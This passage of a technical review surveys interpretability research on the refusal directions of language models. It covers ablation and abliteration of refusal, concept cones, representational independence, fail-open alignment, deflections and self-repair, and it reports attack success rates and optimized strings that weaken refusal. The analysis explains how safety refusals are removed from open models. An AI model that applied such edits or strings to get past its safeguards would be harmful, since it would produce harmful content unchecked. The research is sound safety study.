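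The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal. Adding either direction on harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate was 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions differ, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a similar structure in five model families.

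To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

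The last result is ambiguous evidence that the model still recognises harm without the refusal signal, because subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests. The subtraction may simply push the model towards agreement. If so, the model would answer "Certainly" to harmful requests whether or not it still registered the harm. The experiment shows that the two directions do different things, but it is weaker evidence about what remains after a refusal edit. Reblitz-Richardson's replication also had mixed results. The harmfulness direction flipped 33 per cent of replies in a Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23 per cent at first but none in a better-controlled test.

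If recognising harm feeds the refusal signal, suppressing that recognition should weaken the signal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They identified sparse autoencoder features that influenced refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request, and classed those common to all seven as refusal features and those specific to some categories as harm features. They then set the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt.

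The activity of the refusal features fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Doing the same to a set of random features 100 times the size reduced it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The probability of the answer beginning with "I", as refusals typically do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features.

This supports the view that recognition comes before the signal, so an edit to the signal need not disturb recognition. However, the random control isn't a close match. Yeo and colleagues chose all their candidate features for their alignment with the refusal direction, so forcing the harm features down may also have reduced the signal directly. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) instead ablated a harm direction at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The refusal rate fell from about 94 to about 60 per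 cent, so recognition along that direction evidently contributes to refusal, but most of the refusals remained without it.

Reblitz-Richardson addressed the question more directly by orthogonalizing weights in three models to ablate refusal itself, then testing what was left. In all three, probes trained on the activations distinguished moral from neutral content with perfect accuracy both before and after the edit. These scores rule out a large loss but could hide a small one. The models also judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers.

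| | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after | Correct moral judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the edit eliminated refusals on this test but changed moral judgement by at most three of 48 scenarios. Judging scenarios requires much of the same knowledge as recognising a harmful request, though the two tasks are not quite the same.

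The fact that an edited model still recognises harm does not by itself show that refusal was only suppressed, because a model that never learned to refuse would recognise much of the same harm. In OLMo-3, probes could detect moral content in the activations at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, long before the model learned to refuse. The finished model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. The later layers that survive the edit are stronger evidence of suppression, since a base model presumably has no comparably developed route from r to a refusal.

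### Off-target effects

The edit could also remove more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on orthogonalized models and found little change. For the largest model in each of five families, no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examined four models that reason before answering. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four, but the paper concludes that a single direction separates refusal from general abilities less cleanly in such models.

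The decline in Llama's moral judgement is a clearer case of an edit affecting more than its target. Llama got seven fewer scenarios right after the ablation, whereas ablations of matching size along random directions left its accuracy at about 75 per cent. At half strength, the edit already lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, although the refusal rate was still 90 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal in Llama draws on moral content in general, while in OLMo it depends mainly on a narrower representation of harm. If so, the refusal direction computed for Llama would include some of that moral content.

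*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablating refusal also affects a very different task. The experiment added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and tested whether the model reported an injected thought. Ablating refusal in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of correct detections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the rate of false reports from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Four other models showed similar results. The ablation followed from a suspicion that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this denial shares a mechanism with refusal. If so, the refusal direction mediates a wider behaviour than refusal alone.

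Both tasks at least touch on morality or on something the model might decline to say. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, chose a task that provoked no refusals. "Abliteration" is the popular name for removing refusal by weight orthogonalization. Fafuła took a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, together with an abliterated version of each from the same maker, and asked all four to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. Every model read the same analysts' briefs for 60 companies in each of 18 weeks and answered five times per case, giving 21,600 decisions in total.

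The unedited models made 10,800 of these decisions and never refused, but the abliterated Gemma still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The difference appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market does not explain it. None of the models predicted better than chance.

After abliteration, stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Fafuła argues that a general loss of inhibition would have raised confidence in both. The Gemma change is tiny, although its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. Both abliterated models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Lost ability is unlikely to explain these changes, at least in Qwen, which followed the required answer format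 equally well before and after the edit.

Only one of Fafuła's three preregistered hypotheses, the one about optimism, held up as specified. The planned measure of low confidence showed almost nothing, and Fafuła fixed the list of uncertainty words only after the run. All the decisions come from one task, in Polish, with the model playing a fund's research director. The maker of the abliterated models has not fully published the procedure, so the edit may involve more than removing one direction. The study also did not test models edited along a random direction, so the shift in optimism could come from something the refusal direction encodes, such as a general sense of risk, or from any disturbance of the weights.

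The shift matters to someone using such a model whichever explanation is right. Withdrawing a run-time edit would also remove its side effects, but an abliterated checkpoint keeps them in every task, including tasks where refusal never comes up.

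## Whether the behaviour also runs along other directions

Directional ablation removes one direction and leaves thousands of others. Refusal can survive the edit through re-representation, meaning that some of these other directions also carry it. Some may have carried it before the edit. Others may start to carry it afterwards, because other components respond to the ablation or because the model is trained further. Directions that carried refusal before the edit should be detectable in an ordinary chat model that has had no further training.

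### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector instead of averaging activations, and improved it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Ablating the vector had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

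A single direction found this way blocked refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vector and had smaller side effects. Arditi and colleagues had seen accuracy on TruthfulQA fall after ablation. Ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on that benchmark from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimized direction made the drop 40 per cent smaller on average. Some of the side effects of ablation therefore come from an imprecise vector and not from the loss of refusal.

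The team then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Take n unit vectors b₁ to bₙ, all orthogonal to one another. The cone they span contains every non-zero vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero.

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. It contains b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal and could cancel the effect of the other vector. In a concept cone, every direction has to meet the requirements on its own. The search draws random directions from the cone, scores both these and b₁ to bₙ, then adjusts b₁ to bₙ and makes them orthogonal again. It scores b₁ to bₙ separately because they form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first.

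Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. The worst of these directions became markedly less effective as the number of dimensions grew, so a five-dimensional cone contains regions where ablation works less well. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension than smaller ones did, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model). In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

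### Orthogonal directions that depend on each other

A cone with four dimensions need not contain four mechanisms. Orthogonality guarantees independence only at the moment of the edit. If r and v are orthogonal, ablating v leaves the component along r as it was:

r·(h − v(v·h)) = r·h.

The next layer, however, takes the altered activation as input, so it may add a different amount along r. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half the component along v to the component along r. The component along r normally rises to 3, but it stays at 1 if we ablate v first.

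Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means vector and measured, layer by layer, the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let h be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let h₍ᵥ₎ and h₍ᵣ₎ be the activations at the same layer when the experimenter ablates v or r throughout the model. The directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

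cos(h, r) = cos(h₍ᵥ₎, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₍ᵣ₎, v).

Ablating one direction then has no effect on how strongly the activations express the other, even through later layers. In practice, the search penalizes differences between the two sides of each equation, so it achieves independence only approximately. The condition also concerns only what the activations contain, not how the model uses them, so two independent signals could still contribute to a single decision later in the model.

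The search found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. Each blocked more refusals than a random direction, though those found later were less effective. Either the growing number of constraints made the search harder, or the models had few such directions left.

In Gemma 2 2B, the team also ablated these directions together. Success rose with each direction added, and with four or more it exceeded the success of ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not raise success in this way, which suggests that the new directions are not just repeated estimates of the same vector. Input text can also influence the directions. The team optimized strings of characters to weaken one of them when appended to a harmful request, and these strings overcame refusal 36 per cent of the time,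 about as often as ablating that direction. However, the search optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which the team had produced by editing along the difference-in-means vector. The team acknowledges that this may have hidden other kinds of mechanism.

### How many directions an edit has to cover

The dimension of a cone is the number of orthogonal directions that can each control refusal alone, not the number an edit must cover at once. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured the latter in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably evoke the behaviour when added and suppress it when ablated. Each extra direction up to that number should improve control, and any beyond it should add little.

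Refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one in both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, whether the team added directions or ablated them. The team built its sets of directions by three statistical methods. All three gave good control in Qwen, and two did in Llama. A steering dimensionality of one is therefore compatible with a cone of several dimensions, because any of several directions can be enough on its own.

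Adding and ablating directions gave different results for what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, which includes declining a harmless question because the instructions say to decline everything. In Llama, adding three directions derived from such refusals was enough for nearly the full effect under one of the methods, but ablating as many as five hardly suppressed refusal. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made the answers increasingly incoherent. Ablating the directions for harmful requests also did little to stop the models from obeying an instruction to refuse.

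Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. But they computed the directions for harmful requests from prompts, before the model had answered, and the general ones from activations at the end of complete answers. A vector taken from a finished refusal may capture that the model has just declined and miss its decision to decline. The result shows that five directions obtained this way are not enough, but it leaves open whether a better-chosen one would be. They also tested only two models, with 50 prompts for each type of evaluation.

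Refusals of different kinds of request can also depend on different directions. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of request that Gemma 2 9B declines: requests for harmful content, and questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. For each kind, they found a direction that separates it from neutral questions. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.25. They then switched off sparse autoencoder features associated with one direction or the other, at a single layer.

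Switching off the harmful-content features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Switching off the other set reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35 per cent, while the model still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests. The experiment used at most 20 prompts of each kind. If the pattern holds more widely, some "other refusal directions" have little to do with the refusal that an experimenter has edited, because they are involved in refusing kinds of request that the experimenter did not test.

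### Does the redundancy work as a backup?

Several directions can evoke refusal, yet deleting one often disables it. This looks contradictory if each direction is a separate trigger, because the remaining triggers should still work. The contradiction disappears if the model adds the signals up. Let a and b be an activation's components along two orthogonal directions, and suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever

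0.6a + 0.8b ≥ 4.

A harmful request with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 5, so the model refuses. Deleting a lowers the score to 3.2 and deleting b lowers it to 1.8, so either ablation stops the refusal. For a harmless request with a = b = 0, adding 8 to a gives 4.8 and adding 8 to b gives 6.4, so either addition makes the model refuse. Both directions pass both of the usual tests, but neither is enough on its own to make the model refuse the harmful request. If the model instead refused whenever a or b exceeded 2, it would still refuse that request after one of them was deleted.

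Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe current models as fail-open, a term from safety engineering. An electric lock is fail-open if it unlocks when the power goes out, and fail-closed if it stays locked. When Coalson and Hong ablated the difference-in-means vector in four models, the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose sharply in all of them. They accept that refusal involves several features, but argue that this redundancy is "not functional", since losing one direction is enough to disable refusal. All six jailbreak methods they examined weakened the same direction, by up to 83 per cent, although this alone doesn't prove that the weakening caused the jailbreaks to succeed. Their remedy is to train additional refusal directions into the model.

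The ablation result has another possible explanation, because ablating one direction can remove more than one signal. Suppose a harmful request produces a component of 3 along b₁, the main signal, and a component of 3 along b₂, its backup. The average of many such requests points along b₁ + b₂, and ablating that direction reduces both components to zero. Difference-in-means vectors can be mixtures of this sort. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that the usual vector had a cosine of 0.68 with their harmful-content direction and 0.24 with the direction for questions about the model.

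Representationally independent directions allow a stricter test. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in Gemma 2 2B that ablating the difference in means barely changes how strongly these directions appear in the activations. If they worked as a full backup, the model should keep refusing after the ablation, but it mostly does not. Signals that can influence refusal therefore remain in the activations without preserving it. This supports the fail-open reading better than the fact that one ablation disables refusal.

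The other directions seem to contribute. Ablating at least four independent directions in Gemma 2 2B unlocked more answers than ablating the difference in means did, so some of the refusals that survived the usual ablation must have depended on other directions. The choice of direction also matters, since deleting the independent direction used in the test with optimized strings succeeded in only about a third of cases. The additive model above would produce this mixture of outcomes. A request with a = 6 and b = 8 still scores 6.4 without a, so the model refuses it, but it scores 3.6 without b, so the model answers. "Fail-open" therefore fairly describes what happens when the strongest direction is deleted, but it overstates the case if it means that deleting any refusal direction disables refusal.

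The surviving directions do not produce refusals by themselves, but they still count as part of the behaviour left behind. A small change elsewhere, such as a lower threshold in later layers, might be enough for them to cause refusals again.

### When the edit misses its target

If many refusals survive an ablation, other directions may be producing them, or the edit may have been too weak. Dang and Ngo ablated the refusal direction after the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and the model still began 86 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. They traced the remaining refusals to the geometry of the edit.

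After the last layer, the model only has to turn the activation into a score for every possible next token. Dang and Ngo show that, for a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, ablation at this point amounts to adding a fixed pattern, scaled by the cosine between the activation and r, to the scores. The closer the cosine is to zero, the less the edit changes the scores. Using this formula alone, they correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's answer for 96 per cent of prompts across eight models.

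In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine with r averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. Ablation sets both to zero, so it moves an average harmful activation only 0.32 of the 0.60 that separates it from an average harmless one, a little over halfway. Marshall and colleagues had raised this problem with using zero as the neutral value. It arises here because r partly points along an average that all the activations share.

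Dang and Ngo corrected the direction by removing the part of r that lies along the average harmless activation. The average cosine with the corrected direction was then 0 for harmless activations and 0.58 for harmful ones. The share of answers that opened with a refusal fell from 86 to 19 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 10 to 57 per cent. Affine ablation, which keeps r and corrects only the zero point, raised the attack success rate by a further 12 points. Since the original direction worked once the zero point was corrected, the surviving refusals are not evidence that the model used another direction.

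*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with ordinary ablation. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer of the chat models cut refusals of harmful requests from 92–99 per cent to 2–6 per cent, and ablating it at the final layer alone also eliminated refusal. Ablating a random direction changed nothing, and the study used separate prompts to estimate the direction and to test it. The refusal signal evidently still lay along the estimated direction at the end of the network, so later layers had not moved it to another direction.

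Both figures refer to explicit refusals, so the way the two studies count refusals cannot explain the contrast. The choice of models may explain part of it, and the source of the direction may also matter. Dang and Ngo computed their direction at the last layer, where the shared average is large, while Lee and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which selects a direction for its effect on refusal. A direction selected this way might overlap less with the shared average, but neither study tested the other's direction.

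### Telling a poor estimate from a second direction

A misplaced zero is one way for an edit to fall short. The estimated direction can also point the wrong way. Let t be the direction that later layers respond to, r the estimate, and c the cosine between them. An activation kt has a component of kc along r, so ablating r leaves

kt − kcr,

whose component along t is k(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.9, 19 per cent of the signal survives the edit. With a cosine of 0.7, 51 per cent survives, which may be plenty to cause a refusal.

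This leftover is the part of the single refusal direction that the estimate r missed. Because it is exactly orthogonal to r, it can easily be mistaken for re-representation. A researcher who searches the rest of the space will find that adding it causes refusal and that ablating it along with r stops the remaining refusals, which would suggest a second refusal direction.

The control is to improve the estimate of the direction and repeat the ablation on the same model. If one better direction, or the same direction with a better zero point, stops the remaining refusals, the original edit was incomplete. If the best single direction doesn't stop them but several together do, refusal runs along more than one direction. Ablating an equal number of random directions must not have the same effect, since deleting enough dimensions will damage any model. The test prompts should also differ from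 those used to find the directions, because a direction fitted to a handful of prompts may work only on those.

In Llama 3.2 3B, an edit clearly missed its target. Wang and colleagues suppressed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with one direction, so the refusals that survived Reblitz-Richardson's edit in that model probably survived for the same reason. The studies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

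The results from Gemma 2 2B suggest that refusal runs along several directions, but Wollschläger and colleagues compared joint ablation with the difference in means, when the proper comparison is with the best single direction they could find. This may not matter much, because their optimized direction had blocked refusal about as well as the difference in means in other tests. For general refusal, Wang and colleagues did not search for a direction by its effect on the output, so their result could still reflect poor estimates.

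A researcher can test whether a second direction was already active before the ablation by measuring how strongly the activations express it on the same prompts with and without the ablation. If the strength is the same in both runs, the signal was already there. If it grows under ablation, other parts of the model are responding to the ablation.

### From refusal to deflection

Edits can also change the form of a refusal. In a deflection, the model withholds what the user asked for without openly declining, for example by changing the subject or warning about the danger. Khindkar and Povarova switched off 250 features associated with the harmful-content direction in one layer of Gemma 2 9B at a time, then had a language model sort Gemma's answers to 20 harmful prompts.

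| Features switched off | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At an early layer | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| At a middle layer | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| At layer 31, near the end | 75% | 15% | 10% |

At layer 31, the 15 per cent consists of three answers. The edit also left the direction in place and affected only one layer, so the 75 per cent is weak evidence of what a full directional ablation would leave. The change in wording is more informative. Instead of "I cannot provide instructions", the edited model produced impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The strongest of the features at this layer respond to apologies and safety warnings, while those at the early layer respond to things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. The late edit may therefore have changed how the model phrases refusals more than whether it refuses.

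Another of their experiments supports this. They added the difference-in-means vector for harmful requests while the model responded to ten questions about itself that it already declined to answer. It still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but terms about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The list of terms included some stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic wording. Even so, the vector affects how the model refuses as well as whether it does.

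Dang and Ngo found many more deflections in the same model. Their corrected edit at the last layer removed the opening refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then turned into deflections, often beginning with "Here's the thing" and explaining why the request was harmful. The attack success rate stayed near 14 per cent. An edit at the last layer leaves all earlier layers' computation intact, so the model can detect the harm again at each new token and generate a deflection in other words.

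They checked whether a second direction was responsible for these deflections. They found one that separated deflecting from complying answers and was nearly orthogonal to the corrected refusal direction. Ablating it alone did not change the success rate, and switching between the two directions during the answer did no better than using the refusal direction throughout. A better single direction fixed the failure in Llama 3.2 3B but did not fix this one. The deflections seem to depend on something that no single direction at the last layer controls.

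Counting refusal phrases would miss all of this. Lee and colleagues scored refusal that way, but they also ran a separate safety classifier. Across all their experiments, the two measures disagreed on about a tenth of the answers to harmful prompts. In 92 per cent of those disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. Their finding that final-layer ablation eliminated refusal therefore covers only explicit refusals, and some of the edited models' answers may still have withheld what the prompt requested.

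## Whether other parts of the model compensate while the edit is active

An edit can change what the unedited parts of a model do, because each layer computes its output from the residual stream. When an ablation removes something from the stream, later layers receive different inputs and may produce different outputs. If this restores part of the lost behaviour, the later layers have compensated for the edit. This compensation involves no change to the weights, unlike compensation that a model learns through further training.

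A model can compensate for an edit within a single forward pass or over the course of an answer. A forward pass runs the text so far through all the layers to predict the next token, and later layers can make up for a change in earlier ones. An answer can take hundreds of forward passes, each of which processes the tokens already written, so a model may begin an answer under the influence of the edit and recover later in it.

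### Self-repair within one forward pass

An early example of self-repair comes from the language model GPT-2 Small, which was given sentences to complete, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated these heads and found that a backup head then did some of the copying, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Other heads, which normally make the right name less likely, had a weaker effect than before.

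*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. The paper illustrates the effect with a toy model in which one component writes x, a second writes f, and the output is y = x + f. The value of x equals the input u unless the first component is ablated.

If setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged, the cause could be erasure or self-repair. In erasure, the second component always writes f = −x, so y is 0 with or without the ablation. In self-repair, the second component writes nothing while x is intact and writes u when x is missing, so y equals u either way. Checking only whether the output changed can't tell these apart. But self-repair preserves a behaviour, whereas under erasure the output never depended on the input.

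Real components usually restore only part of what an ablation removes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives two partial explanations. The first is normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. For example, a stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length 1. Ablating the first entry leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second entry is now a quarter larger when the next layer reads it, although no component has written anything new.

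For refusal, this effect is probably small. Dang and Ngo measured an average cosine of 0.32 between r and the activations for harmful prompts in Llama 3.2 3B. At that value, removing the component along r leaves about 95 per cent of the activation's length, so rescaling would enlarge the rest of the activation by only 5 to 6 per cent.

Rushing and Nanda's second explanation for self-repair involves neurons in late layers that partly cancel the output of an earlier attention head. Suppose a head adds 10 to a word's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 7, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

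### What ablation at every layer can block

These studies ablate components, such as a head or a layer, whereas directional ablation deletes one direction, r, from everything that any component writes. As long as the ablation covers the whole model, the model cannot compensate along r. If a later layer responds to the edit by writing along r, the edit removes that output before the next layer can read it, and an orthogonalized layer cannot write along r at all. The opposing neuron in the example above would not compensate either if it and the head both wrote along r, because the ablation would delete both contributions.

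Later layers could still compensate along other directions. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever the score 0.6a + 0.8b is at least 4, where a is the component along r and b is the component along an orthogonal direction, and that a later layer sets b to 6 − a. A harmful request with a = 4 then has b = 2 and a score of 4, so the model refuses. Ablating r sets a to 0, which raises b to 6 and the score to 4.8, so the model still refuses. If b had stayed at 2, the score would have fallen to 1.6 and the model would have answered. Ablating r again at every later layer would not prevent this compensation, because it does not change b.

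Edits at a single layer are more open to compensation by later layers. Those layers can cancel part of a constant steering vector by writing its negative, or restore the component along r after it has been ablated. If either edit fails, the cause may be compensation along the same direction, which an experimenter can rule out by ablating r at every layer.

Ablating one direction at every layer left Lee and colleagues' models with few explicit refusals, so even where other directions compensate, they rarely preserve refusal. Compensation could still explain some of the remaining refusals, and it could matter more for edits that remove less.

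### Features that matter only after an ablation

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report what looks like compensation in refusal itself. They set groups of sparse autoencoder features to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, rather than ablating a direction. They then used a classifier to judge whether the models gave harmful answers to 861 harmful prompts.

Many of the features that seemed necessary for success were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Leaving them out of the ablation still made a large difference, even though setting a feature to zero should have no effect if it is already at zero.

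| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the full ablation | 110 | 2,538 |
| Features found to be inactive | 77 | 1,656 |
| Success with all features ablated | 70% | 33% |
| Success without the inactive features | 372 of 861 prompts (43%) | 103 of 861 prompts (12%) |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes the silent ones to switch on and compensate. In a follow-up experiment, they ablated only the active features and watched the silent ones. In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features became active on tokens that the chat software adds to the prompt. About 97 per cent of these features did so on the first token, a marker that opens every prompt. In Gemma, the activity was spread over more tokens, though the first token was again the most common.

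The team also forced the silent features to high values while the models handled harmless requests, to test whether the features could cause refusals. At moderate values, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher values it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. The same intervention in Llama produced garbled sentences that repeated the word "no". The features can promote refusal in Gemma, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

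The follow-up results also make it less likely that these features are a backup in Llama for harmful requests. In both models, a token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing about the request can reach the first token. A feature that becomes active there is responding to the ablation. The request can influence this only indirectly, because the researchers ablated different features for different prompts. Later positions receive information from the first, so the newly active features could still affect whether the model refuses. But they may be a general disturbance that makes refusal more likely, rather than a backup that detects harm. About 31 per cent of the newly active features had automatically generated descriptions involving punctuation or programming syntax.

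The selection of prompts for the follow-up is another complication. According to the paper, the team kept only prompts where ablating the silent features alone had an effect. Ablating a feature that stays at zero has no effect, so some of the supposedly silent features may have been active at positions the first check did not cover, such as tokens in the answer. Leaving those features out would weaken the ablation even if nothing compensated.

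The paper's control ablated random active features, which unlocked no answers in Llama and five in Gemma. This shows that the chosen features as a whole matter for refusal, but not whether the silent ones do. A better control would ablate the chosen active features plus random silent ones, equal in number to the chosen silent features, and test whether success rises just as much. The chosen silent features were also partly replaceable. When the team left them out and ablated additional features instead, success reached 57 per cent in Llama and 31 per cent in Gemma, close to Gemma's original 33 per cent.

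It is also uncertain whether the same compensation would survive directional ablation. The team started from features whose vectors lie close to the refusal direction. If such a feature becomes active after an edit, much of what it writes is along that direction, and ablation at every layer would delete that part. The experiment therefore shows more about how hard it is to remove refusal one feature at a time than about the weaknesses of removing a direction.

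### Counterweights and the dose law

"Switching on" may be the wrong description. A feature of this kind stays at exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, so a gradual rise in the input can look like a sudden activation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair in general comes from components that respond in proportion to a signal, and already do so before any ablation. An experiment that compares only the intact model with the ablated one cannot distinguish a proportional response from a sudden switch, because it measures nothing between those two states.

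They therefore varied the signal in steps. Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict. Let a₁ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a₂ its activation on the statement's partner. They replaced the activation with

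a(λ) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + λ(a₁ − a₂)/2,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, a dose of 0 places it halfway between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much some later component contributed to the correct verdict. To do this, they replaced the component's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. A positive contribution E supports the correct answer, and a negative one works against it. Over doses from 1 to −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

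E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the core. For example, suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. At a dose of 1, in the unedited model, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. The component is a counterweight, because own and γ are the same at every dose and deleting the signal only removes its opposition. Someone who tested only the deletion would see the component change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might mistake it for a backup.

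Intermediate doses can distinguish a counterweight from a true backup. At a dose of 0.5, a counterweight that follows the line would contribute −0.5, while a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone would still contribute about −2. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of the range over which a component's contribution varied. They note that another smooth curve might fit equally well. That would make the law less exact, but it would not imply a sudden switch. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so they claim the law only between 1 and −1.

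Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights, and 16 were relays, whose contribution to the correct answer shrinks along with the core's signal. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed significance. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers picked directions whose vectors make words connected with truth and falsehood more or less likely.

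The size of a slope could also be partly predicted from the weights. A direction tended to respond more strongly when the vector that the core writes more closely matched the weights through which that direction reads the stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the response is built into the model rather than created by the ablation, but it does not show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. Where the team checked for an effect of normalization, it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation.

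They also returned to the sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This changes how to read much of the original evidence for backup heads. The other three heads did not follow the law, so the result doesn't rule out backup heads.

### Deletion as an uncontrolled dose

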